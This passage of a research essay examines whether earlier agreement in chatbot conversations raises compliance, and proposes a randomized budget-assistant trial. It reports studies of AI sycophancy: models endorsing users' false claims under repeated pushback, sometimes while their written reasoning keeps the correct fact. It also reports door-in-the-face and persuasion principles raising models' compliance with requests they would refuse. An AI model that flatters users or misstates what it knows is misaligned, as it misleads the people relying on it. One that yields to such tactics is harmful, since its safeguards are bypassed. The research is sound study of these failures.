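Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment would be the best test, but that it would be unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behavior to see whether it makes people delusional. An experiment on harmless requests wouldn't have this problem. Logs can show that a pattern exists, how common it is on a given service, and whether the person or the assistant started it, but not what the person would have said next if the assistant had disagreed or if the person had said no.

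### Other reasons for a rising curve

Agreement can rise over a conversation for at least five reasons other than an earlier request or the answer to it.

People may agree more as a conversation goes on simply because they have **more information**. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that favors messages the user wants to hear can lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief. As a simplified example, suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is sabotaging her, and each of ten messages offers evidence that she considers 1.5 times as likely if he is than if he isn't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1, a probability of 86%. She updated correctly on evidence she took to be honest, without feeling any pressure to be consistent.

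**Trust or rapport** may also grow. In the Japanese experiment, people's eating intentions changed more if they had chatted with Yuu before Yuu accepted the advice. The evidence over longer periods is weaker. In the eight-week experiment, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 before the hidden arguments about basic income began, but those arguments still had little effect. Velez and colleagues also tested open persuasion on a separate group who hadn't used the platform. It moved them by 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 among people who had used the platform for twelve weeks. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the comparison provides no evidence that familiarity made people easier to persuade.

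**Fatigue** could make people agree in order to finish. This is a particular concern in studies that require a fixed number of turns, as *Talk2AI* does. A tired person should also agree more readily to things the conversation never covered, and the effect should be gone by the next day. Fatigue therefore can't explain the part of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found a month later, but it could explain some of what had disappeared by then.

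Rating the same statement repeatedly can by itself change people's answers. They may think about the statement more, guess what the researcher wants, or drift toward the middle of the scale because their first answer was unusually extreme. When a model always argues against a person's first answer, this drift looks like persuasion. Moore and colleagues included a good check for the effects of repeated rating, in which people rated one statement repeatedly while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. People who discussed the statement itself changed significantly more, but the published totals imply that only nine people took part in the unrelated conversations.

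The last reason is that **people who disagree leave**. Suppose 100 people start a conversation with an assistant that recommends a savings plan. Sixty rate the plan 70 out of 100, forty rate it 30, and nobody ever changes their rating. Those who dislike the plan gradually leave.

| Turn | People who rate it 70 | People who rate it 30 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
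| 10 | 60 | 10 | 64 |
| 20 | 60 | 4 | 68 |

Average agreement rises by 14 points although the assistant has persuaded no one. A plot of only the 64 people who stayed until turn 20 would be flat at 68, which correctly shows that they didn't change but gives no information about the 36 who left.

Dropout is a minor problem for Hackenburg and colleagues, who lost at most 3.5% of participants after assigning them to a condition. Even if everyone who dropped out would have rated the statement 50 points lower than the rest, including them would have lowered the average by less than 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also filled in the missing answers with those participants' original opinions and got much the same results.

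*Talk2AI* is far more vulnerable to bias from dropout. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and Carrillo and colleagues kept 770 of them, or 29% of those who registered. People who found the model irritating in week one had good reason not to return. The bias is probably worse in logs from ordinary use, because nobody pays users to stay and the late messages in very long conversations come from the people who most wanted to continue.

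### Consistency pressure or accumulated arguments?

The strongest experimental evidence favors accumulated arguments as the explanation. In randomized experiments, models instructed to use facts were more persuasive. Consistency pressure also doesn't easily explain experiments in which a model argues against an opinion the person has just stated. Staying consistent there would mean keeping that opinion, so people shifted their views despite any such pressure, at least at first.

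| Finding | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| Models that made more claims persuaded people more (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Accumulated arguments |
| GPT-4o moved opponents toward its own leaning (Frantzi and colleagues) | Arguments, though nobody varied them separately |
| Acceptance rose early and then leveled off (Sasaki and Inaba) | Either one |
| Risk of distorted beliefs grew during conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Either one, or selection of the conversations |
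| People's own delusional messages predicted later ones (Mehta and colleagues) | Consistency pressure, or staying on the same subject |

The eight-week experiment doesn't support either explanation over the other. The arguments were too brief and infrequent to test accumulation properly, and people had no early agreement to stay consistent with.

Arguments may also explain changes in attitudes better than changes in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI changed both, but the two effects were uncorrelated. In one of its studies, conversations changed attitudes more when people said they learned more from them (r = .85), but the same was not true of behavior (r = −.16). Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for example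 by signing a petition.

If that holds more generally, an assistant could convince someone that she should save more without making her any more likely to link her bank account when it asks. Consistency pressure could be part of what gets people to act, and opinion ratings would be a poor way to detect it.

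## Do AI assistants become more agreeable as a conversation goes on?

When a user keeps insisting on a wrong answer, current models abandon more correct answers the longer the conversation lasts. But they often give in the first time the user pushes back, and a model that has held out for many turns is less likely to give in on the next one. This matters because when an assistant endorses each step a user takes, the user can build on those small agreements to take the next step.

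### How small agreements build on each other

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is bored with her office job and might take a pottery course. The assistant calls this a great way to explore a new direction. Some messages later, she asks whether she could sell her pots. The assistant says that selling builds naturally on the course and helps her set prices. She then writes that since they have already worked out the business side, she may as well quit her job. The assistant replies that this fits everything she has told it and offers to draft her resignation letter.

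She hasn't sold a pot yet. Her case for resigning depends on the price list, which depends on the course, and the assistant approved both when doing so carried no risk. If she had asked at the start whether to give up a salary for pottery, the assistant might have answered more carefully.

Both the user and the assistant can keep this loop going. The user may feel pressure to stay consistent with what she has already said and planned. The assistant generates each reply from the conversation so far, which now includes its own praise for the first two steps.

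Some evidence suggests that assistants contribute in this way. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined 28 replies to users who were considering a change of religion and found appeals to commitment or consistency in 23 of them. The replies often presented the new faith as a continuation of the user's existing values and encouraged small steps such as attending a service. The paper describes these appeals as light to moderate, and attending a service is also sensible advice for someone who is curious.

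The assistant might have endorsed the opposite step just as readily. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. The user may also not notice when an assistant is steering her. In the spoken conversations about feminism that Frantzi and colleagues studied, sycophancy made people feel that the model agreed with them, and this effect was largest when the model was arguing for a side.

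### Pushing the same answer for 25 turns

Researchers usually study whether an assistant becomes more agreeable by having a user disagree with it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate a user who is mistaken and won't change their mind. The conversation opens with a question that contains a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. After each reply, the simulated user picks one of 24 tactics and writes a one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns.

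Tang and colleagues tested each model on 100 false assumptions and 100 questions that assumed a stereotype. A model judge scored every reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for collapse. A reply counted as a collapse only if it stated the false claim as a general truth in the model's own voice, so partial concessions didn't qualify. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 replies.

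| Model | False assumptions, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct position even before any pushing. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 4.6, so this may well be true, but Sonnet 5 still collapsed on about three quarters of the false assumptions.

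These rates are cumulative, so they can only rise with the length of the conversation. To see whether a model becomes more agreeable, we need the rate among conversations in which it hasn't yet given way. Sonnet 5 hadn't given way on 38 of the false assumptions after ten turns, and it gave way on 8 of those (21%) in the next five. Of the remaining 30, it gave way on 2 (7%) in turns 16 to 20. The rate for GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 27% in turns 6 to 10 to 11% in turns 16 to 20. These declines give no sign that the models become more agreeable, and a longer conversation mainly gives the user more attempts. The declines also don't show that resisting makes a model firmer, because the remaining questions may be the ones each model knows best.

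Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning often contained the correct fact even when the model abandoned it in the reply. This was true of 83% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapses on false assumptions and half of the Sonnet 5 collapses that came with written reasoning. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply.

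Models appear to resist pressure better when the simulated user follows a fixed script. With prewritten challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the false assumptions by turn 5. The rate was 33% when the simulated user could respond to each reply using only the script's four strategies, and 50% when it could use all 24 tactics.

### Repetition without new arguments

A model may change its answer just because the user asked again. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) therefore included a control in which the user asked the model to double-check its answer without proposing another. The seven models changed between 0% and 21% of their correct answers after this request alone. Every kind of pressure produced more concessions than this control. SPINE has no such control, so some of its collapses might have happened even if the user had not disagreed.

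*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used a different baseline. The user asked a question neutrally, then pushed the same answer for three turns, either in plain words or prefaced by a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. Averaged over eight models and all question types, the added rhetoric did not make the models more likely to end up endorsing the pushed answer, which they did in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals.

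Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models weakened their position after 44.3% of emotional appeals and 21.6% of plain challenges. However, their simulated user chose each tactic after reading the model's last reply, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. Yang and colleagues used every framing on every question, which makes their comparison more reliable. The best tactic may also depend on the number of attempts. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, claims of authority worked better than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure worked better when repeated.

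The kind of question mattered far more than the wording.

| What the user pushed | Models that endorsed it at the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easily checked factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

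Among the harder puzzles, models gave in to the user in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't reliably solve, compared with 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. When Yang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reason for as long as possible, neither adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle. This suggests that in many cases models give in because they can't solve the problem and the user is confident. That explanation doesn't fit the SPINE conversations in which the model's reasoning included the correct fact, but those conversations were longer, and a model can mention a fact without having checked it.

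The 1.3% for facts also looks hard to reconcile with the collapse rates in SPINE. The adaptive user explains only part of the gap, since the collapse rate in SPINE reached 20% even with a fixed script. Questions built on a false assumption are probably harder to check than requests for a date or a formula.

The result for personal choices is the most relevant to the loop. These choices have no correct answer, so agreeing with one isn't an error, but a user who wants approval will usually get it. The rate of agreement ranged from 38.6% for Grok-4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. Maximum reasoning lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna at about 90%. For every model, at least 92% of the endorsements began at the first push. In the pottery example, the user could reach her resignation letter even if the assistant stayed about equally agreeable at each step.

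Across all the questions, 84% of the endorsements that lasted to the end began at the first push. Basta and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models. In 55 of 56 comparisons, models were most likely to concede at the first challenge, whether the pressure grew stronger over three turns or the user repeated the answer over five.

Neither study included an ordinary conversation before the disagreement, so neither shows whether a long friendly exchange makes that first concession more likely. But Jain and colleagues found that context from earlier interaction often increases sycophancy.

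### Yielding to a user who is right

A low rate of yielding isn't necessarily good, because the user may be correcting a real mistake. Basta and colleagues pushed each model both toward wrong answers and toward right ones, and measured how well it told them apart:

d′ = z(share conceded when the user is right) − z(share conceded when the user is wrong)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that concedes to 60% of users who are right and 10% of users who are wrong scores about 1.5. A model that concedes to 95% of users who are right and 85% of users who are wrong scores only 0.6, although it accepts more corrections.

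GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, the newest models in these experiments, scored 1.5 to 1.8 and gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations. Three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 conceded to nearly all users, whether they were right or wrong. Telling it to change its answer only for good reasons cut its concessions to users who wrongly claimed authority from 97% to 11%, but also cut its concessions to those who were right from 99% to 38%.

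Yielding in words also didn't predict yielding in action. When the same models played customer-service agents, five of the seven, including Llama 3.3, never changed an account for a user who hadn't passed verification.

### Asking after a refusal

In the experiments above, the user pushes one answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, instead tested a sequence of requests, with the model as the one who complies or refuses. Each of 60 target requests asked for a critical opinion, which models sometimes decline to give. Nine models received each target request in four conditions:

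- on its own
- after a larger version of the same request, designed to be refused
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic
- after a large request on an unrelated topic, also designed to be refused

Jordan ran each combination ten times and counted a reply as compliance only if two model judges from other companies agreed.

| Model | Request alone | After harmless question | After refused larger request | Effect of the larger request |
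|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
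| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The larger request raised compliance on four models and lowered it on three. The effects on the other two could be due to chance. It raised compliance on Opus 5 by slightly more than the 33 points that Cialdini and colleagues found in people in 1975, and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro by about two thirds as much.

The unrelated refusal helped to distinguish the effect of having just refused something from the effect of retreating from a larger version of the same request. An unrelated refusal alone raised compliance only on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, and it clearly lowered compliance on five models. Yet on all nine, compliance was higher after a refusal of the related request than after a refusal of the unrelated one. Retreating from a larger request therefore seems to raise compliance on every model, but on some models having just refused anything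 lowers it by more.

The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. This contrasts with Dolinski's finding that people gave to charity more often after a short exchange. Perhaps a factual question leads the model to continue in a factual style, in which an opinion would be out of place. The question wasn't a smaller version of the target request, so this doesn't test foot-in-the-door. The result also shows why the direct-request control matters. The refused larger request cut Haiku 4.5's compliance by more than half relative to the direct request, but would seem to have raised it if compared only with the harmless question.

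The results also depend on what the request is for. When Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public safety benchmarks, the technique did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested, and compliance from Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. Effects found in people therefore don't transfer uniformly to models, or even to one model across different requests, which is a reason for caution when using simulated users in place of people.

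### Does a model have anything to be consistent with?

The usual explanations for why people stay consistent are self-image and remembered commitments. A model can be consistent without either, because its earlier answers in the conversation are part of the text that shapes its next reply. Jordan suggests that after refusing a request, a model continues to follow the policy it stated in the refusal. On this account, the policy still covers a smaller part of the refused request, but a request outside the policy can succeed.

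In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 which of two latitudes was correct for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden, which resembles commitment. The effect disappeared when they said that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma wasn't just copying the visible text, because in a task with obvious answers it usually changed an answer that they had secretly replaced with a wrong one.

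Models can also favor an answer they never gave if the text says it was theirs. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and, for each, a position the model had not favored. GPT-4o switched to that position in 91% of cases when it was presented as the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The effect was much weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted a position presented as its previous answer 12% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time.

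A model's consistency can therefore depend on a label in the text rather than on anything the model did. In Bem's self-perception theory, people also rely on the record of what they have done. But a model in a new conversation may have only that record, without the other memories a person could use to check whether it is false.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) argue that models' likeness to people is informative even without a humanlike mind behind it. They call models "parahuman" and attribute the likeness to training. Models learn from human writing in which people defer to experts, return favors and honor commitments, and training on human feedback then rewards socially cooperative replies. In 126,000 conversations with three models, seven principles of human persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%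 on average, and compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle. Earlier agreement can also weaken a model's refusals.

That is a good record for predictions taken from social psychology. But Jordan found no significant gain from door-in-the-face on any of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Reciprocity was among the seven principles that worked, and Cialdini also uses it to explain why door-in-the-face works on people. The two studies used different requests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that knowing a principle works isn't enough to predict whether a technique based on it will work.

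An AI assistant can also seem humanlike because it reproduces what psychologists have written about people. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed humanlike cognitive consistency that depended on free choice. Vaidis and colleagues didn't find the corresponding effect of choice in students, so GPT-4o may have reproduced the textbook result rather than how most people behave.

In the loop between user and assistant, the cause of the model's behavior matters less than the cause of the person's. The assistant's earlier praise can make further praise more likely whether or not anything like commitment is involved, and starting a new conversation without saved memory removes that influence. But the user still remembers that she has a price list and has told the assistant she is leaving.

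## What experiment would isolate the effect of earlier agreement?

To isolate the effect of earlier agreement, an experiment needs a comparison group that has the same conversation and hears the same explanations but gets no earlier request. None of the published chatbot experiments appears to have had one. A trial with six groups would provide this comparison. The researchers would have to script the assistant's requests, because otherwise the requests would differ between people as the model adapted to each user.

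### Six versions of one chat

Suppose an assistant helps people plan a monthly budget. In the graded version of the chat, it asks for five pieces of information, each more sensitive than the last: household size, job, rent, take-home pay and debts. It then makes the target request, asking the person to upload last month's bank statement so it can compare the plan with their real spending.

The researchers randomly assign each person to one of six versions, which all end in the same target request, word for word.

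| Version | Before the target request | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | That people would have agreed anyway |
| Neutral chat | The person opens five general topics from a menu, such as inflation, and the assistant explains them | That any conversation makes people agree |
| Information only | The same, but the topics are the five kinds of data and why each matters | That people agree because they understand what the data is for |
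| Unrelated requests | The same explanations, each followed by a small favor, such as choosing a color for a chart | That a yes to anything is enough |
| Graded requests | The same explanations, each followed by a request for that piece of data | |
| Graded requests with reminders | The same, then a message listing what the person has shared | |

In the neutral chat, the person asks the questions, because a question from the assistant would already be a small request. The information-only version serves the same purpose as Freedman and Fraser's familiarization condition, in which the caller described the survey but made no request.

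The assistant's explanations must not depend on the person's answers. Otherwise, people in the graded version would get better advice and might upload the statement because the assistant had proved useful. Fixed explanations make the chat less realistic, since useful advice is a large part of why people share data with an assistant.

The reminder comes in a separate message, so the wording of the target request doesn't change. It lists only what the person shared. The other groups get a message of similar length about the topics covered, except the direct-request group, because the rest of its chat comes after the target request.

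Researchers can borrow the graded sequence from studies of self-disclosure. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), a robot asked nine questions that ranged from ice-breakers to deeply personal matters. For the budget trial, a separate group of people should rate the sensitivity of each item beforehand, since the researchers' own ranking could be wrong.

Escalation could also reduce agreement. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein found in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose* (2011) that people revealed more in a survey when the most intrusive questions came first, because each question affected how intrusive the next one seemed. Ilany-Tzur and Fink found the opposite with sign-up forms. The trial therefore needs a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction. A seventh group given the same five requests in reverse order would show whether the escalation matters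 or only the number of requests.

### What to subtract from what

Let p stand for the share of everyone assigned to a version who grants the target request. Each step down the table adds or changes one ingredient, so subtracting neighboring rates separates the ingredients:

- Conversation: p(neutral) − p(direct)
- Explanations: p(information) − p(neutral)
- Small favors of any kind: p(unrelated) − p(information)
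- Requests for data instead of favors: p(graded) − p(unrelated)
- Reminders: p(reminders) − p(graded)

The five differences add up to p(reminders) − p(direct). Suppose the six rates, which are invented here, are 42%, 45%, 51%, 53%, 59% and 62%. The rate for the graded sequence is 17 points higher than for the direct request, which is the classic foot-in-the-door effect. But 9 of those points come from the conversation and the explanations, and would have appeared even if the assistant had made no earlier requests.

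The main contrast should therefore be p(graded) − p(information), which is 8 points in this example. The direct-request control is still necessary, because a chat can also lower agreement, as the harmless question did in Jordan's experiment on models.

Even the main contrast measures the effect of being asked for data, not the effect of agreeing to share it. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes one way to estimate the second from the first. Suppose 80% of the graded group grant at least one of the five requests. If being asked has no effect on the people who refuse all five, the whole 8-point difference comes from the other 80%, and the effect among them is 8/0.8, or 10 points.

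That condition is doubtful, because refusing the earlier request can itself affect how people respond to the target request. If refusing made people feel guilty and raised their agreement to the target request by 10 points, the effect among those who agreed to the earlier request would be 7.5 points. If refusing put people on guard and lowered their agreement by 10 points, the effect would be 12.5 points. The 8-point estimate for everyone assigned doesn't depend on this assumption.

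### Keeping the people who refuse

The researchers should use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps the people who refuse the early requests. Dropping them, as Adam and colleagues did in their banking chatbot study, can distort the result.

Dropping people who refuse the early requests can create a false effect. Suppose 80% of people would grant the early requests, and 60% of them would grant the target request. The other 20% would refuse the early requests, and 10% of them would grant the target request. If the early requests have no effect, 50% of people in both the graded and the information-only group grant the target request (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). If the researchers drop the refusers from the graded group, its rate rises to 60%, and they report a false 10-point effect. They can't drop the matching people from the information-only group, because nobody there had a chance to refuse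 the early requests.

The same problem affects any exclusion based on what happens during the chat. Zhan and colleagues removed 30 people for barely interacting with their chatbot, but the chatbot itself could have put them off. In the budget trial, attention checks should come before random assignment, and the analysis should include everyone assigned, whatever they do afterwards.

The conversation itself can't serve as the treatment. In an example from Fresh and Shin, a therapist and an internet troll are both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll trades insults with it, so the rudeness they experience depends partly on who they are. Similarly, someone who has shared her pay by the fourth turn differs from someone who hasn't, even though both got the same requests.

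### People who leave the chat

Some people will quit before the target request, probably more of them in the graded version. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), 32 people dropped out of the group whose chatbot argued against their conspiracy belief, compared with 3 and 0 in the two control groups.

Suppose each group in the budget trial has 600 people. In the information-only group, 30 leave early, and 291 of the remaining 570 agree to the target request. In the graded group, 90 leave early, and 301 of the remaining 510 agree. The apparent effect depends on how the researchers account for the 120 people who left.

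| Treatment of people who left | Information only | Graded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 51.1% | 59.0% | +8.0 points |
| Count them all as refusing | 48.5% | 50.2% | +1.7 |
| Assume the worst for the effect | 53.5% | 50.2% | −3.3 |
| Assume the best for the effect | 48.5% | 65.2% | +16.7 |

If the outcome is whether people uploaded a statement, it is correct to count everyone who left as refusing, because they didn't upload one. The result then measures the effect of using the graded version, including its tendency to drive people away. A company that wanted bank statements would care about this effect, which is only 1.7 points here.

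The last two rows instead address how many people would have agreed if everyone had stayed to hear the target request. Nobody knows what the people who left would have said, so the researchers fill in every missing answer as a yes in one group and a no in the other, then do the reverse. The gap between the two results always equals the sum of the two groups' dropout rates, here 5% plus 15%. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that the range between such bounds often includes zero, as it does here.

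Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, are narrower but need an assumption. In this case, the assumption is that the graded requests may drive people away but never keep anyone who would have left the information-only chat. Everyone who stayed in the graded group would then have stayed in the other group too, and the information-only group has some extra stayers, about 60 of its 570. The researchers don't know which 60, so they remove 60 noes to get the lowest possible effect and 60 yeses to get the highest:

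- Lowest: 301/510 − 291/510 = 2.0 points
- Highest: 301/510 − 231/510 = 13.7 points

These bounds exclude zero, but they apply only to people who would stay in either version, and they don't include sampling error. With about 510 people in each group, sampling error widens them by roughly 6 points in each direction, so the data would still be compatible with no effect.

With heavier dropout, Lee bounds become almost as uninformative as the worst case. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a workplace experiment in which the researchers had to trim 29.3% of the control group for one task, and an estimate of +15 points became a range from −10 to +31. According to *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026), the standard method also fails if researchers randomize separately within subgroups, unless they use the same proportions in each.

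It is better to prevent people from leaving. Some participants in Zhan and colleagues' pilot studies chatted for several rounds and never returned to the questionnaire, so the researchers added pop-up reminders to the chat window.

### Randomizing each request

Comparing the six groups can show whether the graded sequence works, but not which of the five requests made the difference. In the graded group, people who granted the third request were almost certainly more likely to grant the fourth, but this is very weak evidence that granting one caused them to grant the other.

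Suppose half of the people are open and grant any request with 80% probability, while the other half are guarded and grant any request with 20% probability. No answer influences any other. Of the people who grant the third request, 80% are open, so 68% of them grant the fourth (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%). Of the people who refuse the third request, only 32% grant the fourth. A regression of the fourth answer on the third would produce an estimated effect of 36 points, even though the third answer has no influence on the fourth.

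Controlling for earlier answers only partly separates the effect of earlier agreement from a person's general willingness to agree. Among people who granted the first two requests, those who also grant the third are still 11 percentage points more likely to grant the fourth than those who refuse the third. The third answer provides information about a person's willingness that the first two don't.

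A regression with a separate term for each person's willingness could correct this example, because each person's willingness stays constant. In a real chat, willingness changes: an explanation may impress someone halfway through, so she grants both the third and the fourth request. Qian, Yoo and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes*, warn that the usual regression methods for repeated measurements can give biased causal estimates when treatments or circumstances change over time.

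In a second experiment, the assistant explains why the data matters at each of the five turns, and the software flips a virtual coin to decide whether the assistant also asks for it. Everyone receives the same target request at the end.

This is a micro-randomized trial, a design that researchers developed for health apps. In BariFit, a weight-maintenance study that Qian and colleagues describe, the system randomly assigned each participant, every morning for 112 days, to receive either a text reminder to log their food or no reminder. The outcome was whether the participant completed the log that day.

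For the budget chat, the effect of making request t on the answer to the next request is

P(yes to request t+1 | request t made) − P(yes to request t+1 | request t skipped)

where both groups include only people whose coin for turn t+1 came up heads. Restricting the comparison this way causes no bias, because a separate coin made that choice and it has nothing to do with how willing anyone is. If the software flips all five coins at the start, people who leave early still have an assignment for every turn, and the researchers can count them as not granting the request.

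Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, call this kind of quantity a causal excursion effect because it compares two short departures from the trial's usual routine. They express it as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If 55% agree after a request and 50% agree after a skipped one, the ratio is 1.1 and its logarithm is about 0.095.

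The estimated effect of a request also depends on how the requests are assigned. If a fair coin decides whether a person gets each of the five requests, most people get two or three, and only one in 32 gets all five. The effect of the fourth request is therefore estimated after a random mixture of earlier requests, and it may differ from the effect after an unbroken sequence, so the second experiment can't replace the six groups.

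Fair coins also give the most precise estimates. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) notes that extreme probabilities such as 0.1 or 0.9 increase uncertainty. If the assistant made each request only 10% of the time, the study would need about 2.8 times as many people for the same precision.

The design has already worked with a language model. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) had 25 psychotherapy students practice on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the system randomly chose one of four review exercises, a median of seven times per student. On a seven-point scale, students rated the exercise that combined AI feedback with reflection on specific remarks 1.29 points higher than the simplest exercise.

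In that trial, students rated the exercise after only 91 of 171 sessions, and those who found it useless may have been less likely to rate it. A software fault kept some exercises from appearing, and Louie and colleagues treated the students as unavailable for those sessions. In a micro-randomized trial, people should count as unavailable only for reasons that arise before they are randomized, such as driving. This fault occurred only in some conditions, so excluding the affected sessions could bias the comparison. Louie and colleagues also repeated the analysis with those sessions counted as available.

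### How many people?

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the two agreement rates the researchers expect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, so that a sequence with no effect produces a significant result only one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the trial detects a real effect of the expected size four times in five. The gap appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

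For two rates centered on 50%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Gap | Comparable effect in psychology | People per group | Six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 points | Foot-in-the-door, prosocial requests; low-ball | 85 | 510 |
| 17 points | Foot-in-the-door under optimal conditions | 132 | 792 |
| 8 points | Door-in-the-face, behavior | 610 | 3,660 |
| 5 points | Smaller than any of these averages | 1,570 | 9,420 |

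Planning for 17 points would be a mistake because the published averages may be too high and come mainly from requests to help others. Many of those experiments also compared a first request with no contact, so their averages correspond to p(graded) − p(direct), which is probably larger than the main contrast in the budget trial.

If the true gap were 8 points, a trial with 132 people per group would produce a significant result only about one time in four. A trial with 610 per group could detect that gap, and a null result would also be informative because the confidence interval would extend only about 6 points on either side of the estimate. An effect of 5 points could still matter to a company with millions of users, but detecting it would require more than twice as many people.

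These figures are for a single contrast. If the researchers treated all five contrasts as equally important and wanted to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, they could test each at the 1% level, which would raise the sample needed to detect an 8-point gap from 610 to about 910 per group. Naming one main contrast in advance and calling the others exploratory would keep the requirement at 610.

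In the second experiment, every participant contributes to the estimate for every turn, which makes it more efficient in one respect. With 1,220 people, about 610 get any given request and 610 don't, which is enough to detect an 8-point effect of that request on the final answer. But a single request probably has a smaller effect than the whole sequence. If five requests contributed equally to an 8-point effect, each would add 1.6 points, and detecting an effect that small would take about 15,300 people in each group. A smaller trial could still estimate the average effect of all five turns together.

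A pilot study should adjust the target request until about half of the direct-request group agree, because almost everyone or almost no one may agree to a badly chosen request. The pilot has to use real people. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) put simulated people through the 1966 soap experiment. They agreed to the home inventory 33.3% of the time whether they had answered the first survey or only agreed to answer it. In the original experiment, the rates for those two groups were almost 20 points apart. Among simulated people who got no first call, 8.8% agreed, less than half the real rate.

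### Saying yes, doing it and standing by it

The budget trial can measure agreement when the person types "yes", when she sends the bank statement, and a week later, when the researchers ask whether she would make the same choice again.

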